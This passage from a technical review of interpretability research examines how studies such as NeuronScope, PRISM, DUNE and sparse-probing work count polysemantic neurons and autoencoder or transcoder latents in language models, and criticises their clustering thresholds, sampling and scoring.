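A theoretical problem is that the entries of $h$ are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. If we rotate the first two axes in the example by 45 degrees, the neuron fires as before, but both embeddings become $(4, 0, 0)$ and the distance falls from 1 to 0. Foote argues that using the model's own vectors reduces the risk of imposing outside structure, but the choice of axes is itself a structure, and the neuron's activation doesn't depend on it.

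### How the threshold sets the count

Foote ran 10,000 passages of web text through GPT-2 Small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. Foote then grouped each neuron's examples with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It stops when the closest remaining groups are further apart than a threshold, which Foote set at 0.5.

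To illustrate the effect of that choice with invented numbers, suppose a neuron responds to knives, forks, dice and poems. Knives and forks are 0.40 apart, dice and poems are 0.70 apart, and the average distance between the two pairs is 0.82.

| Threshold | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | knives; forks; dice; poems | 4 |
| 0.50 | knives and forks; dice; poems | 3 |
| 0.75 | knives and forks; dice and poems | 2 |
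| 0.90 | everything together | 1 |

The neuron has three unrelated senses, and a threshold of 0.5 gives that count only because knives and forks are 0.40 apart in the example. If they were 0.55 apart, the same threshold would give four. No single threshold can be right for every neuron, because the distance between embeddings doesn't show whether two groups share a meaning that a person would recognise.

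Foote's main example has this problem. At a threshold of 0.5, a neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small has six clusters, but two of them concern numbers of events. A reader who merged those two would count five senses at most. Foote says neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in this model. Foote keeps the full tree of merges, so readers can see which clusters lie close together, but reports no counts at other thresholds.

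Clustering is more clearly useful for finding rare senses. In another of Foote's neurons, the main behaviour outnumbers the secondary one by almost 50 to 1. At exactly 50 to 1, a random sample of ten excerpts would miss the secondary behaviour about 82% of the time, and a sample of a hundred would miss it about 14% of the time.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of product to split units into simpler subunits. They cluster the products with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. HDBSCAN determines the number of groups, but the user sets the minimum group size, and a lower minimum gives more groups. Bağcı and colleagues adjust this minimum, or the number of examples, until the total number of subunits is close to the size of the sparse autoencoders in their comparison.

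For one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, this meant about 25 subunits for each original unit. The three units described in detail were split into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. These figures reflect the target more than the number of meanings the units have. The units are coordinates of the MLP block's output, not neurons. One of them responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet a single description of it scored 0.93 on an automated test.

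### NeuronScope

The largest comparison between model families, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), clusters language models' descriptions of each neuron. It covers four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B (Meta), Gemma-2-2B (Google) and Qwen3-4B (Alibaba), using text from chatbot conversations and the web.

Their worked example is neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama. GPT-4o is first given excerpts on which the neuron is highly active and generates broad raw explanations that keep every plausible cue. The three for this neuron are words such as "calculate" and "compute", the beginnings of comments and lines of code, and incomplete or faulty code.

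GPT-4o then splits these explanations into single conditions, each written as a full sentence that starts with words like "This neuron activates when". The example lists 16 conditions. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and HDBSCAN clusters the vectors into groups of at least two. The program keeps the sentence nearest the centre of each group, which leaves six sentences for neuron 8893.

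In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites each of the six sentences for up to five rounds. Each round produces eight candidates, and the program keeps the one with the best simulation score on held-out text. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, but it couldn't change the number of descriptions, because the grouping was already complete.

| Model | Layers | Mean number of descriptions | Mean score after rewriting |
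|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 |

At face value, the average neuron has about five senses in Llama and two to two and a half in the other two models.

### What NeuronScope counts

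The six final descriptions of neuron 8893 all concern code: stray symbols such as #, plus signs that mark added lines, # at the start of a Python comment, faulty code, unfinished code, and the first character of a comment line. The first, third and last could all describe the same #. A single label such as "symbols at the start of lines of code, especially comments" would cover most of the list.

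The first description also mentions oddly placed or empty double curly brackets, which are almost certainly not in the original text. The procedure marks activating tokens before showing the excerpts to GPT-4o, and the explanations printed for another neuron have double curly brackets around the activating words. GPT-4o seems to have described these marks as part of what activates the neuron.

Meanwhile, the one candidate for an unrelated sense has disappeared. Two of the 16 conditions concern calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions it. Calculation may never have been a separate sense, since code comments often begin with words like "calculate". If it was one, the procedure counted several facets of code as senses and lost the sense that a reader would most want to know about. (The printed list of conditions must be incomplete, because nothing in it corresponds to the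 descriptions of faulty and unfinished code, so it isn't possible to trace exactly where calculation dropped out.)

These problems arise because NeuronScope clusters sentences about a neuron's activating texts. Liu and colleagues define a neuron's senses as separate subsets of those texts, which is close to the definition used here. But two differently worded sentences about the same texts can fall into different groups, so more varied wording can raise the count of senses without any change in the neuron.

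*NeuronScope* gives descriptions for eight neurons, all in Llama, and neuron 8893 is not unusual among them. The last column below gives one possible meaning that covers all of each neuron's descriptions.

| Layer and neuron | What the descriptions name | A shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 8893 | comments, symbols, added lines, faulty or unfinished code | symbols and line starts in code |
| 5 / 2941 | altered spellings, irregular letter strings, odd runs of vowels or consonants | unusual spelling |
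| 5 / 6025 | fields being accessed, keywords such as "Select", function parameters | fields and parameters in code |
| 5 / 10873 | joined words in domain names, brand names and programming | words run together |
| 5 / 12085 | the town of Rolla, towns known for an institution, towns anywhere | names of towns |
| 10 / 6064 | "traits", "common", references to shared features | things in common |
| 10 / 12241 | ordered instructions, a "combo" of two video-game items, "succession" | sequences and combinations |
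| 20 / 7122 | verbs of obligation, "is" and "be" in definitions, "be" as a main verb | statements of what is or must be |

A few of these are debatable. "Statements of what is or must be" is rather broad, and joined words in program code have little to do with brands. But none of the eight neurons seems to combine meanings as unrelated as dice and poetry. The table has 27 descriptions, or 3.4 per neuron, but a reader who merged related ones might count only eight senses, or one per neuron. These neurons mostly illustrate facets of one meaning, even though Liu and colleagues chose them to illustrate polysemanticity.

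For five of the eight examples, Liu and colleagues also print a single label from an existing method. These labels are long, but they cover nearly everything in the separate descriptions. The label for neuron 12085 is arguably better than NeuronScope's three descriptions. It lists American towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater and includes the university or state that often appears nearby, whereas one of NeuronScope's descriptions covers towns anywhere in the world. So the examples provide little evidence that single labels miss unrelated senses.

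In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues compare their full procedure with the same procedure without rewriting. Both versions have the same number of descriptions, so the scores don't test whether five descriptions together predict a neuron's activation better than one well-written label does. Liu and colleagues would need to show this to support the counts.

Grouping activating texts would avoid the problem of repeated sentences, but it could still count one word as two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to texts containing ambiguous words. About 57% of the pairs of texts that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word, such as *bank*, rather than bringing together two different concepts. Correcting for this removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and from 10.4% on average across layers. They consider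 the correction conservative because it covers only the 50 neurons that best detect each word.

### From a mean count to a share of neurons

Even an exact mean number of senses per neuron would not determine $P(S)$, the share of neurons with two or more unrelated senses. Suppose the mean is 2.4. If 60% of neurons have two senses and 40% have three, $P(S)$ is 100%. If 72% have one sense and 28% have six, $P(S)$ is 28%. Liu and colleagues report means but not distributions.

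The clustering program may also have affected the lower counts. The HDBSCAN software they cite doesn't return exactly one group unless the user turns that option on, and the only setting they report is the minimum group size. If they left the option off, a neuron with one clear meaning would have produced either no groups or at least two. Means of 2.2 to 2.5 would then be close to 2, the lowest possible count for a neuron with any groups, and couldn't show that the typical Gemma or Qwen neuron has two meanings.

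Liu and colleagues sampled only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which is 1.4% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons may respond to more things than others do, or to one broad thing, such as the verb "to be". Either way, the sample can't represent the whole layer. It might be more useful for estimating a rate weighted by how often each neuron is active, but only if the counts separated unrelated senses from facets of one sense.

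### The difference between model families

Llama's average count is a little over twice that of either other model. The gap appears in all four layers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation among 200 neurons. The explainer, text sources and clustering settings were the same throughout, so the descriptions of Llama's busiest neurons do seem to fall into more groups.

This may be because Llama's neurons have more unrelated senses or more facets, or because GPT-4o found them harder to describe and wrote more varied guesses. The scores would fit any of these explanations, since Llama's descriptions predict activations less well than those of the other models, and layer 10, the Llama layer with the highest count, has the lowest score in the comparison. The number of sentences clustered also limits the count. With a minimum group size of two, 16 sentences can form at most eight groups.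 Liu and colleagues don't report how many sentences each model's neurons produced.

The comparison also can't separate family from size. Llama has 8 billion parameters, Qwen 4 billion and Gemma 2 billion, and the three differ in training data and design. Qwen has twice as many parameters as Gemma and almost the same counts, which is some evidence against a simple effect of size, but this is only one pair of models. Testing several sizes from each family would help. A control in which GPT-4o described excerpts chosen at random, instead of by neuron activation, would also help by showing how many "senses" the procedure finds when there are none.

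### What earlier probing found

Before these clustering methods, the best evidence that neurons in language models have unrelated senses came from sparse probing. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect a chosen feature of the text from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, this method finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

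For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", they found many early-layer neurons that almost perfectly separated the term from other phrases containing one of its words. But these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, so none identified "social security" on its own. Summing the activations of three of them did so almost perfectly, because each fired on different unrelated phrases. The senses of these neurons are unrelated by almost any standard, so they are much stronger examples of polysemanticity than the eight from Llama.

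In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest examples for one neuron in the smallest model came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A labeller working from these examples would probably have called it a German neuron and missed "prime factors" and the many other phrases that activate it.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed to have one meaning, such as French text, code in the Go language, or US patent documents. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model increased its average prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%.

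They avoided claiming that these neurons have exactly one sense. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, which a reader could accept as part of the same meaning. Rare senses are a bigger difficulty, because a sufficiently rare one won't appear in random samples or summary statistics. For example, one neuron detected the titles of scientific papers very well, but more than half of its activations came from section headings. Headings are related to titles, but the summary score would not have revealed an unrelated second sense.

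Probing suggests that early and middle layers differ, and Gurnee and colleagues found supporting evidence in the weights. Roughly the first quarter of layers had the large input weights and strongly negative biases that they expected from heavy superposition. But probing finds neurons that match features chosen in advance, so it can't measure what share of a layer's neurons have several senses. NeuronScope shows no comparable drop after the early layers. Its counts are nearly flat in Gemma and Qwen and peak at layer 10 in Llama. Because they mix facets with unrelated senses, these counts are only weak evidence against a difference between early and middle layers.

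### Whether different senses produce different activation strengths

Whether a unit's top examples show a second sense depends partly on how strongly that sense activates the unit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that concepts sharing a unit often activate it in different ranges. For each concept, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations it produces, and assign it the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$.

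Their units are coordinates of a hidden state, mostly in the second-to-last layer, rather than neurons in an MLP block. Their concepts are the categories of labelled datasets, such as business and sports news. They call a unit polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one category. A coordinate that is large on all text would meet this definition. They find that positive and negative film reviews share over 60% of their most active units in GPT-2, but this is little evidence that those units have unrelated meanings.

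The separation is also stronger in some models than in others. The table gives the share of comparisons between two categories in which their activations overlapped very little or very much.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encyclopedia topics | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | news | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | encyclopedia topics | 67% | 9% |
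| GPT-2 | emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | news | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | encyclopedia topics | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | news | 18% | 28% |

"Often" is accurate for BERT but not for Llama. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to sort text into these categories, which may have pushed the categories apart, but they did not fine-tune Llama. Within GPT-2, the categories overlap substantially in the early layers and begin to separate around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

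An experiment on Llama shows how much the ranges still overlap. When Haider and colleagues zeroed the 30% of coordinates most active for one encyclopedia topic, accuracy fell by 99 percentage points on that topic and by 91 on other topics. When they zeroed those coordinates only where the activations were within the topic's range, accuracy on the topic fell by the same amount, but accuracy on other topics fell by 66 points. Most of the damage to other topics remained, as one would expect from ranges that are five standard deviations wide.

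Weak activation probably explains some, but not all, of the senses that labels omit. Where the activation ranges overlap, as they mostly do for Llama's categories, quantile sampling may add little, because the top examples may already include both senses.

### The missing percentage

No study seems to have randomly sampled a language model's neurons and reported what percentage have several unrelated meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of the field, says that individual neurons "often" respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

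Foote clustered the examples for all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small but reported typical distances rather than the share of neurons with more than one cluster. That share would have counted facets as well as separate meanings. Bağcı and colleagues give a figure for a whole layer of an image model. With one group of settings, their method split 673 of 768 output coordinates (88%), but they had chosen settings that would produce about four subunits per coordinate, so a high share was almost guaranteed.

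A random sample of 200 neurons from a model would be enough for a useful estimate of the share, with a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. NeuronScope processed four times as many for each model. It would be harder to decide, for each neuron, which groups of texts share a meaning.

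## Neurons and autoencoder latents under the same test

Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping that latents will have fewer second meanings than neurons. Testing this requires the same procedure for both, because a different clustering threshold or a wordier explainer could create a gap between them. NeuronScope's counts cover only neurons, so they don't allow this comparison.

### Five descriptions for every unit

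In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) applied one procedure to neurons in two language models and to latents in two others. The neurons come from the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents come from autoencoders for the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2. The Gemma 2 autoencoders are from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each model, they randomly chose about 20 units with published labels from each of three layers (early, middle and late).

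For each unit, PRISM works as follows:

1. The program ranks web excerpts of 512 tokens by the unit's mean activation and draws 1,000 of them, evenly spaced, from the top 1%.
2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means clustering divides the vectors into exactly five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group, with brackets around the most active tokens, and writes one description of what they share.
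4. The embedding model turns the five descriptions into vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_5$, and the program averages the cosine similarity of the ten possible pairs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\tau_i\cdot\tau_j}{\|\tau_i\|\,\|\tau_j\|}$$

Kopf and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the unit is polysemantic. Gemma Scope's descriptions were the most alike in all the layers tested. Llama's neurons had the least similar descriptions, which were often almost as different from one another as descriptions picked at random from other units. The scores didn't consistently rise or fall from early to late layers.

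At face value, Gemma Scope's latents come closest to having one meaning each. But the results don't give a share of polysemantic units, $P(S)$, for neurons or latents, because Kopf and colleagues set no score below which a unit counts as polysemantic.

It would be hard to choose one. Suppose two descriptions of the same sense have a similarity of 0.9 and two descriptions of unrelated senses have a similarity of 0.3. If four of a unit's five descriptions concern one sense and the fifth concerns another, six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.3, for an average of 0.66. A unit with five loosely related facets, where each pair scores 0.66, has the same average, even though only the first unit has an unrelated second sense.

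### What the five clusters contain

Every unit gets five clusters, no matter how many senses it has. Kopf and colleagues argue that this is a minor problem for units with one sense, because the five descriptions will be similar and the score will be high. They acknowledge that five clusters may not capture all of a unit's main concepts.

Another difficulty is that k-means groups the excerpts by their overall topic, whereas Foote's neuron embeddings group them by what made the neuron fire. A latent that responds to expressions of time might get one cluster of recipes and another of match reports. If Gemini identifies the expressions of time, all five descriptions will mention them. This is roughly what happened with one Gemma Scope latent, whose descriptions all refer to time and differ only in the context.

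But if a latent has two unrelated senses that both appear in texts on every subject, each cluster will contain both. The five descriptions could then be similar mixtures of the two, which would give a high score. For example, one description of a GPT-2 Small latent is "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". The two may be connected, but the score would not reflect their difference, because it measures only how similar the descriptions are to one another.

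The choice of excerpts also affects the result, because PRISM ranks them by mean activation over 512 tokens, which favours senses that recur within a text. For the latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, a page of a biography that names Socrates 20 times would rank far above a news story that mentions Los Angeles once. If a rare sense accounts for only 10 of the 1,000 excerpts, k-means is unlikely to give it its own cluster.

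On the other hand, the top 1% of excerpts includes weaker activations than a list of top examples would. For some neurons in one late layer of GPT-2 XL, the weakest excerpts in this range had only 5 to 15% of the neuron's maximum activation. This should help PRISM find senses that are common but moderately weak.

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM's scores with human judgement on eight units. Seven participants read the same clusters that Gemini had read, wrote their own labels and rated from 0 to 1 how similar the labels for each unit were. Their ratings broadly matched PRISM's scores. For example, one participant rated a GPT-2 XL neuron 0.40, and its PRISM score was 0.38. The similarity of the embedded descriptions therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of how similar people find them. But because participants saw only PRISM's clusters, they couldn't identify a meaning that PRISM had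 missed when choosing or grouping the excerpts. Kopf and colleagues also selected the eight units as representative cases rather than at random.

### Neuron 3815

The best-known case from PRISM is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI listed in 2023 as an interesting neuron that was "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. They add that the clusters differ widely in mean activation, but that texts written to match the descriptions activate the neuron well.

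Numbers, periods of time and indefinite articles may be related, however. English speakers say "a week", "an hour" and "a hundred", and "a" often means "one". A single label such as "words that introduce an amount or a countable thing" might cover all three.

Personal opinions are harder to fit under such a label, and they would be a real second sense if they activated the neuron by themselves. But they may only be the subject of the texts in one cluster. Almost any 512-token passage of opinion contains many indefinite articles, so it would activate a neuron that responds only to "a" and "an". Testing the neuron on passages of opinion without articles or numbers would help settle this. Until someone does, neuron 3815 is only a candidate for an undocumented sense.

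### Whether the descriptions fit the units

Similar descriptions are evidence of a single meaning only if they are accurate. To check accuracy, Gemini writes ten texts to match a description, and the program compares the unit's mean activation on those texts and on 1,000 random ones. The result is an AUC, the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

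The conference version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares PRISM with several methods that write one label per unit. The first row below gives the best of these for each model.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-label method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
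| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last row makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single description even if all five are guesses. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The average AUC fell to 0.52, but the best of five still reached 0.65. Descriptions of randomly grouped sentences did about as well, at 0.54 and 0.68. PRISM's actual best-of-five score of 0.85 is far above both controls, so at least one of its five descriptions usually fits a GPT-2 XL neuron, but a typical one fits no better than an existing label.

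Using more clusters raised the best score and lowered the average. With one cluster, and therefore one description per neuron, the AUC was 0.75. That is higher than the average for five clusters, but it doesn't show that one description is enough, because the AUC, like generation scoring, doesn't penalise a label for omitting a sense.

The scores for latents are much weaker. PRISM's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, the most uniform of all, average 0.43, which is worse than chance, while the ordinary Neuronpedia labels for the same latents reach 0.62. The PRISM descriptions may be too vague. Five versions of "informational text from websites" would be very similar and would predict almost nothing. If so, the uniformity comes from Gemini's wording and isn't evidence that each latent has one meaning.

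An AUC can also be low because the latent doesn't activate on the test texts. For GPT-2 Small, only 13% of PRISM's descriptions produced texts that activated the latent more than random texts did on average, yet the mean AUC was 0.51. The most likely explanation is that most of these latents activated on neither set of texts, since standard software counts a tie as half a point, which pulls the AUC toward 0.5. Ten texts may be too few to activate a latent that needs a specific phrase. We can't tell how many senses a latent has from a vague description or from its failure to activate.

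The descriptions of Llama's neurons differ greatly from one another, but they barely predict activation, with an average AUC of 0.52. The differences may therefore come from Gemini describing five unrelated subjects that happened to appear in the excerpts, rather than from the neurons having many senses.

The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. PRISM's best-of-five score on GPT-2 XL was 0.85 with Gemini, 0.71 with DeepSeek R1, 0.61 with Phi-4 and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. PRISM scored higher than the older labels each time, which is what Kopf and colleagues wanted to establish. But changing the model that writes the texts shifted the score by up to 0.27, nearly as much as the 0.31 gap between GPT-2 XL's neurons and Gemma Scope's latents.

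Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than autoencoder latents. But they tested neurons and latents in different models, and they took the neurons from MLP blocks and the latents from the residual stream. The difference in reliability could therefore be due to the model or the part of the model, as well as to the autoencoder.

### One layer, with and without an autoencoder

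Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoid the first of these problems by comparing a layer's own coordinates with latents from an autoencoder for that layer. They use Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state after the last block, not neurons in an MLP block.

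The concepts are the classes of labelled datasets, as in the earlier work on activation ranges by some of the same researchers. The classes are four parts of speech, four types of news (AG News), emotions, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) and types of named entity.

Their first measure is overlap. For each class, they list the 80 units with the highest mean activation, then divide the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, the overlap is about 38% for Gemma's coordinates, about 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000.

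These percentages understate how much the lists share. With four lists of 80, an overlap of 38% means 36 to 57 units appear on all four, depending on how the remaining units are distributed, and an overlap of 18% means 18 to 37 do. The autoencoder therefore reduces sharing considerably, but a sizeable group of latents is still among the most active for every part of speech.

This kind of sharing has little to do with whether a latent has unrelated senses. A latent for financial news will probably fire on both nouns and verbs, so it may appear on several lists although it has one meaning. A latent that responds to the names of rivers and chess openings fires mostly on nouns, so it would look specialised even though it has two unrelated meanings.

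### Separability

Fereidouni and colleagues also consider overlap too crude, for a different reason. A unit may be active for several classes but at clearly different strengths, and they suggest that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. They therefore measure how well a unit's activation separates the classes. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations on class $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is

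$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if all classes produce the same distribution of activations and 1 if no two distributions overlap. The score for a layer or an autoencoder is the mean over its units.

| Units | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
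| 16k latents, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 16k latents, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 65k latents, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| 65k latents, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek coordinates | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every autoencoder scores higher than the coordinates of its own model on every dataset. The effect of width is less clear. Fereidouni and colleagues' main comparison is between 65k latents with an L0 of 93 and 16k latents with an L0 of 116, so the wider dictionary is also sparser. When the wider dictionary is less sparse (an L0 of 197 against 116), it does better on only two of the five datasets.

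Part of the autoencoders' advantage comes from a scoring rule that gives 1 to any unit active for only one class. The rule makes sense for a latent that fires on thousands of sports stories and no other news, but a latent that fires on a single story also gets 1, whatever it responds to. A latent that fires on two random stories from four equally common classes gets 1 a quarter of the time. The average latent in the 65k dictionary is active on about 0.14% of tokens, compared with 0.71% in the 16k dictionary, so more of its latents are likely to get a perfect score by chance. The model's own coordinates are active on every token, so the rule never applies to them.

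Among units that are active for several classes, the score is higher when each class activates the unit at a different strength, even if the unit has several meanings. A unit that responds strongly to one of DBpedia's 14 classes, and weakly and in the same way to the other 13, detects its class perfectly but scores only 0.31, below the average for Gemma's own coordinates. With four classes, the same kind of unit would score 0.64. A unit that responds to all 14 classes, each in its own range of strengths, would score 1.

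Such a unit would be about the worst case for labels, because the senses that activate it less strongly may never appear among its top examples. So a higher separability score is compatible with more undocumented senses.

Fereidouni and colleagues find mixed signals in separable units. Latent 5997 in a 65k dictionary distinguishes types of news well. On a story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract, its activation was within the range for business but shifted towards the range for science and technology. They consider this consistent with polysemantic encoding, but one would also expect it from a latent that tracks a single graded property, such as how much a story is about commerce.

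The score is more informative about editing a model. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one class at a time by weakening the activations typical of that class, and measured how much more accuracy fell on the target class than on the others. This difference correlated with separability at 0.77 across both models and all datasets.

A cruder removal method showed that classes still share latents. In the 65k-latent autoencoder (L0 93), zeroing the latents most active for one part of speech lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on that part of speech and by 68 on the others. Doing the same for a news category lowered accuracy by 67 points on that category and only 7 on the others. When Gemma's own coordinates were zeroed instead, news accuracy fell by 28 points on the target category and 19 on the others. The autoencoder isolates news topics much better than the coordinates do, but its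 most active latents for a part of speech do not isolate it at all.

This is good evidence that latents are more selective than hidden-state coordinates for some broad subjects. But MLP neurons would be a more demanding comparison, and Fereidouni and colleagues don't include them.

### Ambiguous words

Broad classes such as "business news" can't show whether a latent mixes two specific meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer distinction, the senses of single words. Its test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with two gaps called "space", and different meanings in the rest, as with outer space and the space between someone's teeth.

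The test compares the latents that are most active on the word in each sentence. An autoencoder passes on a pair of sentences if the same latent is most active in both when the meanings match, or if different latents are most active when the meanings differ. Always answering "same" or always answering "different" would give an accuracy of 50%.

On layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 latents to 67% with about 49,000, then levelled off at 66% with about 98,000. Minegishi and colleagues trained these autoencoders on sentences from the same collection as the test. The autoencoders also weren't very sparse. One with about 25,000 latents had an L0 of 531, in a layer with 768 coordinates.

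The public autoencoders they tested are closer to those that people label.

| Public autoencoder | Same latent, same meaning | Same latent, different meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Gemma, the same latent ranked first about as often when the meanings differed as when they matched. Its accuracy of 52% on 1,112 pairs is within the margin of error of chance. GPT-2 Small's autoencoder responds to meaning to some extent, but the same latent still usually ranks first for both senses of a word.

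The 62% and the 70% are shares of sentence pairs, not of latents with several senses, and one latent that is active on many words could account for many of those pairs. More importantly, a latent that fires on "space" in both sentences may represent the word itself, as Ait Hou and Hwa's results suggest. Minegishi and colleagues found that latents separated the senses better from about layer 6 of GPT-2 Small onwards, which fits that explanation.

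Passing the test is no more conclusive than failing it. If one latent ranks first when "space" means outer space and another when it means a gap between teeth, the first could also respond to chess openings. The test would not detect this, because it measures the latent only on the word "space".

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and one of their examples suggests this. They list the tokens that the top latent makes more likely for each of two senses of "ball". For the formal dance, the first and third tokens are "oons" and "oon", which complete the word "balloon". For the object used in games, the list includes "handler" and "player". The autoencoder passes on this pair because the two latents differ, although the first latent seems to have more to do with spelling than with dancing.

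## Transcoder latents compared with neurons

The latents in these comparisons came from sparse autoencoders. Transcoder latents are more natural to compare with neurons because they replace the neurons of an MLP block, but researchers first compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders.

### Transcoders and autoencoders

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) examined 100 latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They drew 50 at random from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the inputs to the same MLP block. They then shuffled the latents and looked for a pattern in each one's top examples without knowing which of the two it came from.

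| Reading | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable and context-free | 6 | 16 |

Chance could easily produce a difference as small as 41 to 38. The gap is larger in the last row, which counts interpretable latents that seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, as a latent for the word *bank* would. So the autoencoder may have had more latents that represent a word rather than one of its senses, though the result comes from one layer of one small model.

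Dunefsky and colleagues' reading of the latents provides little evidence about second meanings. They checked whether each latent had an interpretable pattern but didn't check for more than one, and they looked only at the top-activating examples.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used automated labels and sampled the whole activation range. The labelling model was given 40 activating excerpts for each latent, four from each tenth of the range. The scorer then judged 50 other activating excerpts, five from each tenth, and 50 on which the latent was inactive. The table compares autoencoders for MLP outputs with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output so the latents needn't reproduce the linear part of the block's behaviour. Each dictionary had 32 latents active per token, and each score is an average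 over about 500 latents.

| Model | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

Ordinary transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues trained only for Pythia-160M, scored almost as well as skip transcoders. Their labels also held up better on weak activations than the autoencoders' labels. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that transcoder latents probably represent a single concept over more of their activation range.

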